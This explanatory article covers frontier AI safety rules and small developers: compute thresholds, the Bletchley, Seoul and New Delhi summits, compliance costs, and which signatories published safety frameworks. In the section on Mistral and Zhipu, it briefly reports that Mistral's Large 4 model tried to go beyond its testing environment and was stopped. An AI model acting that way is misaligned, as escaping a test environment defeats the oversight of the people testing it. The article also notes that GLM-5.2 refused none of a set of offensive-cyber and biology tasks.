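# Small AI developers and frontier safety rules: summit commitments, compliance costs and exemptions by size

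## Small AI developers, frontier models and why size matters for rules

Frontier safety rules are the pledges and laws under which makers of the most capable AI models test those models for severe dangers and publish how they do it. They began as voluntary commitments that governments and leading AI companies announced at international summits from November 2023 on. Lawmakers in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have since written much of the same content into law. Mostly the same few very large companies took part in the negotiations each time, although most companies that make AI products are tiny.

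A small AI developer might be a ten-person company that sells software for sorting job applications, built on a language model rented from OpenAI. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the voluntary pledge that OpenAI, Google and other large developers made around the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, do not apply to this company because it never signed them and has no model of its own to test. A law on AI in hiring, however, could apply in full. If the company trained its own model or altered someone else's, frontier rules might also apply.

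### Four kinds of small developer

A small AI developer is a company with few staff or little revenue that builds AI models or products. The cutoff for "small" varies. British statisticians call a firm micro if it has up to nine employees and small if it has ten to 49. California and New York apply the full duties in their frontier laws only to developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue, so a company with $400 million in revenue would not face them.

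Within any of these lines, small developers do very different work:

- A *downstream developer* builds products on a model made by another company and leaves the model itself as it is. The hiring firm above is one.
- A *fine-tuner* takes an existing model and trains it further on specialised data, for example on legal contracts, which changes how the model behaves.
- A *small-model developer* trains modest models of its own from scratch, often for one language or one industry.
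- A *small frontier developer* has few staff or little revenue but a model close to the best in the world. The Chinese company DeepSeek is the example that comes up most in debates about American state bills.

One firm can be several of these at once. The distinction matters because a claim such as "AI safety rules hurt startups" may be true of fine-tuners but not of downstream developers.

Nobody publishes a count of each kind, but there are good figures on company size. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* (2025) identified 5,862 AI companies, of which 70% were micro and another 15% small, so 85% had fewer than 50 employees. That share has changed little from the 88% in government data available shortly before the first summit in 2023. The government published a newer edition on 29 October 2026. London Business News, in *Britain's AI investment boom is creating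 winners*, reported from it that the sector's revenue grew 41% in 2025, to £33.6 billion, so the mix of sizes may have shifted since.

The 85% figure needs some caution because the researchers left out companies that merely use AI, and they concede that the line between using AI and building on someone else's has become hard to draw. They found the firms largely through company websites and used language models to sort them. Their count also includes service providers and data centres as well as model makers. London Business News describes many of the startups that attract investors as applying existing AI to a commercial problem rather than trying to build new models. Some companies surveyed by the UK government also worried about their dependence on foreign language models. Both points suggest that downstream developers are the largest group by a wide margin.

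### Training compute, thresholds and safety frameworks

Most lawmakers use training compute to decide which models count as frontier models. Developers train a model by running a vast number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips to adjust its parameters in small steps. Training compute is the total number of those operations, however fast the chips perform them. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP).

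At 10^15 operations a second each, roughly the scale of a modern data-centre chip, a hundred chips would perform 10^23 operations in just under 12 days. Reaching 10^26 operations, a thousand times more, would take ten thousand such chips nearly four months. A well-funded startup could manage the smaller run, but the larger one is beyond almost everybody.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested after vetoing an earlier frontier AI bill, defines a threshold generally as a simple decision rule that gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds a set value of some quantity. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, used 10^26 FLOP. The EU chose 10^25 for its heaviest duties on models, and California and New York later used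 10^26.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites a count by the research group Epoch AI. As of May 2026, Epoch listed three models above 10^26 FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. These are outside estimates, but they show that the heaviest rules apply to few developers and that an ordinary small-model developer is far below their thresholds. In the EU, basic duties (technical documentation and a copyright policy) begin much lower, at 10^23 FLOP. A 12-day run on a hundred chips reaches that level, so the EU's lighter rules can cover a small firm that the American rules do not.

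Compute is a rough proxy for danger. Bommasani and colleagues point out that most risks rise gradually while a threshold applies at a single point, and that lawmakers tend to pick what they can measure. Judging by capability, they named eight frontier models as of March 2025, including DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Only one of the eight, Grok 3, is also on Epoch's list of models above 10^26 operations. Defining "frontier" by capability therefore covers a different set of companies than defining it by compute. The EU partly addresses this by allowing its AI Office to designate individual models below 10^25 operations for the heaviest duties.

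The main duty of a developer covered by the rules is to publish a safety framework, which explains how it tests for severe risks, what level of risk it will not accept and what it will do if it reaches that level. CSIS compared nine sets of rules and proposals: six American state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by the AI company Anthropic. All nine included duties to write such a framework, publish it, assess the risks and reduce them.

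The developer starts from a list of harms, which in the American bills includes help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. The developer then tests whether its model could contribute to them, sorts the results into tiers and decides in advance which safeguards each tier calls for. It may black out sensitive passages before publishing. Most of the laws and bills also require the developer to review the framework, generally at least once a year, and to report serious incidents, often within 15 days and within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

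Most of this would serve little purpose for a downstream developer, because the model's supplier holds the weights (the trained parameters) and does the testing. A small-model developer could do the work, but would probably find that its model has none of the dangerous abilities. The difficult case is the small frontier developer, which has a real risk to assess but perhaps no staff who know how to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

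### Rules on models and rules on uses

Frontier rules apply to whoever trains a powerful model, regardless of what customers later do with it. Other rules apply to AI used for sensitive purposes, such as hiring, credit or health care, even if the model is weak. Much of the argument over small firms goes wrong because people confuse the two kinds of rules.

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models, including frontier ones, in one part and high-risk systems in another. High-risk systems, the Act's term for AI in listed sensitive uses, are subject to its heaviest product duties. In the United States, separate laws usually cover the two. By 2025 Colorado, for instance, had enacted a duty of care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which applies to both the developers of AI systems and the organisations that deploy them. California's frontier law applies only to developers of frontier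 models.

The ten-person hiring firm has no duties under the frontier rules because it trained no model. It may have many under rules on uses, because its product helps decide who gets a job, and switching to a smaller model would not reduce them. A company that fine-tunes a model falls in between. The EU places light transparency duties on it for modifying the model, and the rules on uses also apply if its product is for, say, medical diagnosis. A company that trains a chess engine may have no duties under either set of rules.

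Founders rarely separate frontier safety rules from other AI policy, and this was true before the laws existed. For *What do startups want from the AI Safety Summit?*, Alvarez Pineiro (2023) asked British founders that question when the summit's announced subject was frontier AI. Rafie Faruq of the legal startup Genie AI wanted clearer copyright law, Yan Zhang of PolyAI wanted access to government data for training, and others wanted better tax credits for research. These requests are sensible, but a safety rule for frontier models would neither grant nor prevent any of them. James Clough of Robin AI came closest to the summit's subject. He wanted safety regulation that deals only with serious risks, and thought that including young companies would counter the suspicion that big technology firms were using safety to capture the regulators. That suspicion does concern frontier rules, and it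 rests on an economic argument about cost.

### Fixed costs and the case for exemptions

A fixed compliance cost is about the same for firms of any size, so it takes up a larger share of a small firm's budget. For example, a hypothetical duty costing €300,000 a year would take up 20% of a yearly budget of €1.5 million, but 0.03% of a budget of €1 billion.

If the small firm spends the whole €1.5 million on its ten people, the duty costs as much as employing two of them. In Britain, dedicated AI companies raised £6.3 billion in 917 deals in 2025, according to London Business News, but rounds of £100 million or more took about 60% of the money. There can have been at most about 37 such rounds, so the remaining deals averaged less than £2.9 million each. One year of the hypothetical duty would take roughly a tenth of a round that size.

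The example assumes that the whole cost is fixed, which is truer of some real duties than others. Writing a safety framework and reviewing it every year takes about the same effort for one model as for ten, so that cost is close to fixed. Testing costs grow with the number of models. Incident reporting costs little until something goes wrong, which is one reason Bommasani and colleagues consider it a comparatively cheap tool. Small firms can also buy help, which other small firms have begun to sell. For example, the London startup AI Score, which raised $5.4 million in September 2026, makes software that helps organisations find compliance risks in their use of AI. The cost of real duties is disputed, above all for the EU's high-risk rules. The example can't settle that dispute, but it shows why the same sum can be trivial to one firm and ruinous to another.

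The argument for exempting small developers is that fixed compliance costs favour large firms, which can spread them over more revenue and may end up with fewer competitors. The argument against is that the harm a firm causes does not depend on its size.

Both sides appeal to proportionality but mean different things by it. Bommasani and colleagues say well-designed regulation imposes burdens that match the risk and that firms have the resources to meet. For frontier rules, at least, both tests support light burdens on a downstream developer, because it adds little risk and has few resources. The tests conflict for a small frontier developer, which may pose a large risk but also has few resources. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had this conflict in mind in 2024 when he vetoed a bill aimed at the most expensive models, warning that smaller, specialised ones might prove "equally or even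 more dangerous".

Bommasani and colleagues see four things lawmakers could measure to decide which developers to exempt, all with precedents in other fields. The first is the size of the developer, as in American workplace safety rules, which excuse firms with ten or fewer employees from keeping certain injury logs. That would spare the hiring firm, but also a ten-person frontier laboratory. The second is what the model cost to build, in compute or money, which would spare nearly all small developers but miss any firm that built a powerful model cheaply. The third is what the model can do, for example how well it finds software vulnerabilities. This measures the danger most directly, but someone has to run the tests before anyone knows who is exempt, which brings back part of the fixed cost for a small firm. The fourth is the number of users, which the EU uses when it puts stricter rules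 on online platforms with 45 million monthly users, but this would miss a dangerous model with a few hundred users.

Bommasani and colleagues advise choosing a measure that fits the purpose of the rule. By that standard, headcount is a poor test for a rule against catastrophic misuse, because it doesn't measure what a model can do. It is a much better test for deciding which firms to exempt from paperwork. California and New York combined compute and revenue, giving up some coverage of small frontier developers to spare firms that could not easily bear the burden.

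## The Bletchley summit and the startups that were not invited

The British government hosted the first international summit on the dangers of frontier AI, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Before and during the summit, small developers and their investors complained that large companies were about to settle the rules without them.

The guests were government ministers, heads of AI companies, academics and members of civil society groups. The organisers planned for about 100, but the UK government later counted about 150 in its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

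The UK government limited the summit to two risks in its introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). One was misuse, such as using AI to prepare a biological attack or a cyberattack. The other was loss of control over advanced systems that stop following human intentions. The government left bias, misinformation and the automation of jobs to national policy and to other international bodies, such as the Council of Europe.

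### What governments and companies agreed

The best-known result was the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement by the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China. No company signed it. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, states that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, including by testing them. The signatories encourage "all relevant actors", a phrase that could include smaller firms, to be open about how they plan to measure and limit harmful capabilities. They also agree that countries should consider the importance of "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation. The declaration has no clause about company size and sets no deadlines or penalties.

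On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU agreed with leading developers on a more specific plan to test the next generation of models before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to support independent testing, and Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to do some of it. Mistral AI and xAI were less than a year old then, so a young company could take part if it was building large models.

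### The complaints

Critics on the startup side said that their products did not pose the risks on the agenda, that they had no say in rules that would later apply to them, and that large companies would shape those rules to their own advantage. The evidence is quotations in news articles and a few opinion pieces. None of it comes from a survey of small AI firms, so it is unknown how many of them agreed.

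Lewis Liu, chief executive of Eigen Technologies, told Verdict that concerns about privacy, intellectual property and liability were holding many businesses back. He doubted that the summit would address these concerns, because Big Tech's priorities and exaggerated doomsday scenarios seemed to be driving the agenda. Ekaterina Almasque, a general partner at the venture capital firm OpenOcean, made a similar point in The Next Web's *Bedazzled by big tech, the UK's AI summit is overlooking big issues* (2023). She compared the organisers to a startup that worries about its stock market launch before it has raised its first money. Hector Zenil, founder of the healthcare startup Oxford Immune Algorithmics, suspected that chief executives with money in large language models had influenced the summit's choice of subject.

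Victor Botev, chief technology officer and co-founder of the Oslo startup Iris.ai, complained most directly about having no say. He told The Next Web that smaller firms and open-source developers often pioneer new ideas but go unheard on regulation, and that the organisers had missed an opportunity by giving most of the places to world leaders and big technology companies, though he was still hopeful about what the summit could achieve. Yan Zhang, chief operating officer of PolyAI, told Alvarez Pineiro that a "consortium of lesser-financed voices" should have a seat at the table. Rafie Faruq of Genie AI wanted something more permanent, with panels, committees and a way for startups to send feedback to the government.

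Zhang was also unsurprised that legislation tends to favour larger players. Alex Davies-Jones, a Labour shadow minister, had warned in July that "the big players" would dictate regulation in their own favour, according to PoliticsHome's *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government's AI Safety Summit*. Neither pointed to a particular rule that a large company had asked for.

Some of the headlines claimed more than the articles supported. Verdict reported that small and medium-sized businesses were calling for more representation, but it quoted only two executives. One was Liu, who criticized the agenda. The other was Diana Kennedy, chief technology officer of the large health insurer Bupa, who expected the summit to do some good. Almasque, one of the most quoted critics, is a startup investor.

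### Matt Clifford's reply and the guest list

Matt Clifford, one of the prime minister's two representatives for the summit, had answered the complaint about invitations a month before the summit opened. Clifford also ran Entrepreneur First, which helps people start technology companies. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023) reports that he acknowledged many startups and investors wanted to come, but said the venue was small and the discussion had to be focused.

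He also had a reason of principle, which Tech Monitor reported more fully. Because the summit was about frontier risk, he argued, the companies attending should be those that build the most powerful models. He wrote that firms with potentially dangerous systems should face more scrutiny and "companies with a narrower focus should be free to innovate". He knew of the fear that big companies would "pull up the drawbridge" and insisted that the aim was the opposite. On this view, attending the summit mainly brought scrutiny, and a small firm lost little by not being there.

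The guest list only partly fits that explanation. The UK government's list of confirmed attendees in *AI Safety Summit* (2023) includes several small model developers, such as Conjecture, Imbue and Adept. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 34 technology companies, of which 18 were large and established and 16 were startups or scaleups. Most of those 16 were older and bigger startups or scaleups, such as Faculty AI, founded in 2014. PoliticsHome's report that only top technology firms had places was therefore wrong.

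But the list also includes Sony, the chip designer Arm and the cybersecurity firm Darktrace, none of which was building the most powerful models, so the subject of the summit does not fully explain why PolyAI could not come. Botev's, Zhang's and Liu's companies are also missing from the list. The complaint about exclusion is fair for firms like these but weaker for startups that trained their own large models.

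### What a small firm had to do afterwards

The summit did not require the ten-person company that sells hiring software, or a company training a modest model for one language, to test a model, publish a document or report to anyone. Even the large companies in the testing plan had only made a promise.

The critics were right that the agenda had little to do with their products, as the government had said in advance. But the narrow scope also worked in their favour, because the duties governments were discussing were only for frontier developers. A broader summit on privacy, copyright and liability would have been more relevant to Liu's customers, but also more likely to end in obligations for them.

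The UK government consulted smaller businesses outside the summit. Its summary of these consultations, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), describes 24 events, including roundtables with venture capital firms, and partnerships with the trade body techUK and the Founders Forum. Participants raised the startups' main worry, that complex rules and compliance costs could favour technology giants. They also warned that Britain might suffer regulatory capture, with rules that serve large organisations, often foreign ones. Officials noted that a view in the summary might come from a single participant and that they had not asked anyone for evidence. The Declaration comes closest to addressing these concerns with the word "proportionate".

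The guests' proposals for the future gave startups a better reason to want a seat. According to the chair's summary, several guests wanted to turn voluntary commitments into law eventually. Some suggested that developers should have to prove a model safe before releasing it, at least above a certain level of capability. Others wanted governments to test models early in training. Guests also debated open-source models, which some thought especially risky and others thought good for innovation.

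The debate over restricting the release of open models mattered to small firms. A company that downloads a free model and fine-tunes it for legal contracts would lose the model it builds on if governments restricted such releases. Small firms had some allies on this issue at the summit, because Hugging Face, Stability AI and Mistral AI, which all distribute open models, were on the guest list. There is no public record of what they said.

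The evidence from Bletchley is weakest on whether large firms would shape the rules to their advantage. The Declaration places responsibility mainly on the large companies. A duty to test could still help them in the long run if it became a fixed cost for any newcomer trying to build a frontier model. Much would then depend on which companies count as frontier developers. The signatories defined frontier models as those that match or exceed "today's most advanced models". If "today" means November 2023, more small companies will qualify each year as good models become cheaper to build, but few ever will if the standard moves with the technology.

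### Paris and New Delhi

The summits after Bletchley dropped "Safety" from their titles, though the AI Seoul Summit, which produced the Seoul commitments, still dealt with safety. Paris held an AI Action Summit in February 2025, and New Delhi held an AI Impact Summit in February 2026. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some policymakers said the shift from governance to commerce began in Paris. *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?*, an opinion piece by Nadesalingam, complains that the meetings have come to resemble trade fairs.

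Startups with work to show had more to gain from a trade fair than from a closed meeting on catastrophic risk. For the Paris summit, the organisers chose 50 projects from around the world to show how AI could serve sustainable development, according to techUK. Before the summit, British officials also briefed techUK's members online and took their questions. As at Bletchley, the summit placed no new duties on small firms, because its closing statement was a non-binding text between governments.

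Startups had a much larger part in New Delhi than at Bletchley, where the British prime minister's showpiece conversation was with Elon Musk. According to *PM to inaugurate India AI Impact Expo 2026 on 16th February* (PMIndia, 2026), a press release from the Indian prime minister's office, more than 600 startups would exhibit alongside the summit. In January, Narendra Modi had met 12 companies that were developing models for India and called startups "co-architects" of the country's future (PMIndia, 2026), although one of the 12, Tech Mahindra, is a large IT services company. Free Press Journal's *PM Modi Lauds Founders of AI, Deeptech Startups In Roundtable* reported that he held another roundtable with 16 AI and deep-technology startups.

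Small Indian developers also signed voluntary pledges, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group, a consultancy, names 11 of the signatories. Seven are international companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere. The other four are Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*, from the news agency IANS, describes these four as India-based innovators.

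The host government had already chosen to back all four of these developers, so they are poor evidence of what an independent startup would sign. India's Press Information Bureau (2026) lists them among the 12 developers that the government selected from more than 500 proposals. An engineering university, IIT Bombay, leads one of the four, BharatGen.

The companies pledged to publish anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use their AI systems, so that policymakers can study the effects on jobs and productivity. They also pledged to improve testing in underrepresented languages and cultures. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, has made this second pledge a checkbox in its *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, a form for AI developers.

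The testing pledge adds little work for a company that specialises in Indian languages, which has to do similar testing anyway, and more for a developer that works mostly in English. The usage pledge is harder for a small firm, because collecting, anonymising and writing up the data is largely a fixed cost. Signatories face no penalty for doing little on either pledge.

Neither pledge is about misuse or loss of control. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that people at the summit had discussed such dangers in the corridors with more urgency than ever, but that the official outcome reflected none of this. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was more positive and hoped the pledges would start a process leading to binding agreements.

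The governments' own statement, the New Delhi Declaration, is also voluntary. The version published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the EU and a United Nations agricultural fund as endorsers. The word "safety" does not appear in the text. The section on secure and trusted AI recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of policy that enables innovation.

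Startups therefore gained recognition at a summit with very little regulation to influence. This would have pleased Almasque, who wanted governments to help build an AI industry. It did much less for Botev, who had asked for a voice in consultations on regulation.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain has since tried to bring safety back. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and called for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact". Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its leaders to agree the Compact at their Manchester summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026).

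The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), set out four guardrails:

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The announcement does not mention small firms. It has no exemption by revenue or headcount and no compute threshold, and it refers to "developers" and "AI companies". Burnham consulted the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind beforehand and planned to speak to OpenAI's chief executive, which suggests he has the largest developers in mind. If the Compact covers only them, Clifford's principle from 2023 still holds and most startups will not have to do anything.

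If "developers" turns out to mean anyone who trains or modifies a model, the effect on small firms would be considerable. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, by the Labour MP Byrne (2026), includes a transcript in which the prime minister suggests that independent experts could be "potentially embedded within the AI labs". Even one embedded expert would be a serious burden for a ten-person company.

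The guardrail about bad actors could also affect firms that the Compact does not bind. Burnham told MPs that developers should concentrate their models in the hands of good actors. That is hard with open-weight models, because anyone can download their trained parameters. If governments took the principle literally, small companies that build on such models might lose access to new ones.

All of this depends on countries agreeing, and the United States, the most important of them, may not. President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute, which Sunak's government launched at Bletchley under another name, is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Those standards may give the first indication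 of whether the Compact will treat small developers differently from large ones.

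## The Seoul commitments and the smaller companies that signed them

In May 2024, six months after the Bletchley summit, 16 AI developers agreed to the Seoul commitments at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea. Four more joined in February 2025. Several of the 20 are small beside Google or Amazon, so their record gives some idea of whether smaller developers try to keep frontier safety promises and whether they can.

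### What the signatories promised

The main promise is to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. That gave the first 16 signatories a little under nine months. The text, copied in AGORA's online archive of AI policy documents as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs under three "outcomes".

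Under paragraphs I to V, signatories agree to assess the risks of their frontier models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. They also promise to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they chose them and give specific examples. They agree to describe the safeguards that will keep risks below the thresholds and what they will do if a model reaches one, and to keep investing in better methods. Under paragraph VI, they agree to assign people and "sufficient resources" to this work. Under paragraphs VII and VIII, they agree to tell the public how they are carrying out the commitments and how outsiders are involved in checking them. They may withhold details that would increase the risk or reveal trade secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit, but should still share these with trusted bodies such as their home government.

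The strongest promise is in Paragraph IV, where signatories commit, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. For example, suppose a company's threshold rules out any model that lets an untrained person make a known pathogen. If tests show that its new model can do this and no safeguard fixes the problem, the company has to stop.

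Each company sets its own thresholds. It should take advice from trusted outsiders, but nobody has to approve them, and the company may change its approach later if it publishes its reasons.

Four large signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have since weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally when a model comes close to a danger threshold, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded nine companies. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the experts called this "moving the goalposts". A smaller signatory that still applies paragraph IV literally would be stricter than these larger competitors.

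The commitments apply only to the companies that signed them, which do not include DeepSeek. No regulator checks the frameworks, and a company that breaks its commitments faces no penalty beyond bad publicity. Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024).

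### Which models count as frontier

The signatories define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", and all references to models in the text mean frontier models only. The definition has no compute threshold and names no test. The Seoul text omits "today's" from the phrase "today's most advanced models", which governments had used at Bletchley. This suggests that the bar rises with every new release from the leading companies.

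Read strictly, the commitments' definition of frontier AI excuses most of the smaller signatories from most of the work. A company whose best model is six months behind OpenAI's has no frontier model, and therefore no risks to assess under paragraph I. But the promise to publish a framework has no exception for companies that are behind, so such a company would have to publish rules for models it has not built yet.

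A company can set a danger threshold more honestly before it has an expensive model waiting for release. But a small firm could reasonably be unsure what the Seoul commitments require of it. It might write a full framework that it will not need for years, a thin one that satisfies nobody, or none at all.

### The twenty signatories

The first 16 companies to sign were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. The UK government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that companies were added only once, on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, named the new signatories as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI.

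Seven of the 20 are much smaller than the rest of the field:

- Magic, in California, builds models that write code and says openly that it is aiming for artificial general intelligence.
- Cohere, in Canada, sells language models to businesses.
- Mistral AI, in France, releases many open-weight models.
- Inflection AI, in the United States, was one of the companies in the Bletchley testing plan.
- Zhipu AI, which now calls itself Z.ai, is a Beijing company that researchers from Tsinghua University founded in 2019.
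- MiniMax, also Chinese, makes language models and chatbots that play characters.
- 01.AI, a Chinese developer of open-source models, was founded by Kai-fu Lee, a former executive at Google and Microsoft.

The commitments don't vary with company size, so "smaller" here only means smaller than companies like Google. Zhipu and Mistral have little in common with a ten-person company that sells hiring software. Zhipu was worth $7 billion when it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, according to CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models. Mistral raised €3 billion in its latest funding round, as CNA's *France's Mistral launches AI model it says outperforms some Chinese rivals* reported in October 2026.

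### Who published a framework

By December 2025, twelve of the 20 signatories had published a safety framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed such frameworks in 2023. The twelve were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows that six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

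Of the seven smaller companies, then, two had published. Of the other 13, ten had, and two more had published something that partly fits.

| Smaller signatory | Joined | Framework by December 2025 | Later information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | February 2025 | Yes | |
| Cohere | May 2024 | Yes | |
| Mistral AI | May 2024 | No | Still none on 3 June 2026 |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | May 2024 | No | Still none on 3 June 2026 |
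| Inflection AI | May 2024 | No | |
| MiniMax | February 2025 | No | |
| 01.AI | February 2025 | No | |

The June 2026 information comes from the Future of Life Institute, which did not grade the other five. By then, approaching legal deadlines in the EU and American states had begun to push the largest developers to act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks. Anthropic, for example, wrote a separate compliance framework that covers California's law and the EU AI Act. Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models but had still not published a framework under either pledge. Zhipu has also signed a similar set of Chinese commitments without publishing a framework of its own.

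Some of the large companies were slow too. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, reviewed the first 16 signatories soon after the Paris deadline. It found that most had failed to deliver every part of the promise, and it named Meta and xAI alongside Mistral, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). An earlier edition of METR's list had seven companies with nothing published. Nvidia then published, leaving five of the smaller companies and a state-backed institute in Abu Dhabi.

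The count does not prove that cost is the reason some companies did not publish a framework. MiniMax and 01.AI joined three days before the deadline and could hardly have met it, but they had ten more months before the December list. Magic joined on the same day and did publish. Mistral, with billions of euros in funding, could afford to pay a few people to write a framework.

The Future of Life Institute ranked Mistral last of nine companies on AI risk management in July 2026. *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*, an AFP report carried by Boursorama, reports the company's reply that the index was designed for closed models and penalises open-weight ones, because customers who download a model decide for themselves which controls to build around it. Mistral also said that it complies with the EU AI Act.

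The objection may be fair for some of the index's 37 indicators, but it does not explain a missing framework. A developer can write down its thresholds whether or not it plans to release the weights. The decision to release a model matters more when the weights are open, because the developer cannot take them back. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu also release open weights, and all three ranked above Mistral.

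A company without a framework may still take some of the precautions a framework is meant to ensure. Before releasing the weights of its Large 4 model in October 2026, Mistral let cybersecurity specialists, selected partners and state authorities attack a version with fewer restrictions. Its vice-president of science told Reuters, in the CNA report, that the model had tried to go beyond its testing environment and that the company had prevented it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety testing because the model had become better at finding and exploiting software flaws.

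These are sensible precautions, and outside testing is among the practices that Seoul signatories affirm. But they don't include a rule that outsiders could hold the companies to. Zhipu did not publish a threshold in advance, so nobody can tell how dangerous GLM-5.3 would have had to be for the company to withhold the weights permanently. This matters because the nonprofit SaferAI found the previous version, GLM-5.2, only a few months behind leading American models on cyber and biology tasks. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber and dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI set.

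### What Magic and Cohere wrote

METR checked all twelve published frameworks for nine common elements and found seven in Magic's and four in Cohere's.

Magic's *AGI Readiness Policy* covers four dangers that also worry the largest developers: cyberattacks, AI that automates AI research, AI that copies itself and survives without human help, and possibly help with biological weapons. For each, Magic describes a level of ability that would call for strong safeguards. In biology, a model would reach that level if it enabled a malicious non-expert to make a viable pandemic agent, or an expert to make a new biological threat.

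Magic calls these levels illustrative, and it did not yet have detailed tests for them. It promised to develop the tests with experts before releasing any frontier coding model. Until then, it would rely heavily on ordinary benchmark scores to judge its models' capabilities. This order makes sense for a company behind the frontier, because the expensive work comes only if the company succeeds. METR found that Magic's policy commits it to halting development but not deployment, while paragraph IV of the Seoul text covers both.

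Cohere's *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* focuses on risks that a business customer would recognise. It lists malicious uses, such as malware and child sexual exploitation, and harmful outputs, such as insecure code or illegally discriminatory results. In the framework, METR found safeguards for releasing models, protection for model weights, internal accountability and a process for updates, but no capability thresholds, schedule for evaluations or conditions under which Cohere would stop.

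This probably suits Cohere's customers better than a chapter on pandemic agents would. But it leaves out the Seoul text's central question, which is when a company would refuse to release a model. Cohere could argue that it has no frontier model to withhold, and under the strict definition it may be right.

A company's size does not determine how thorough its framework is. Nvidia's framework has five of METR's nine elements, Cohere's has four, and G42's has all nine. Magic is one of the smallest signatories, but its framework has more of the elements than Nvidia's or xAI's.

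### The White House pledges of 2023

An older set of promises allows a closer look at size. In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 companies to sign eight voluntary commitments, and Apple signed in 2024. Cohere and Inflection AI were among the 15. The eight commitments reappear almost item by item in the Seoul text, as a list of "current best practices" that signatories affirm:

- attack their own models to find weaknesses, and let outsiders do the same (red-teaming);
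- share information about risks;
- protect unreleased model weights;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- label AI-made audio and images;
- report what models can and cannot do;
- study risks to society;
- work on problems such as disease and climate change.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned those commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers independently scored each of the 16 companies, using only what the company itself had made public by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

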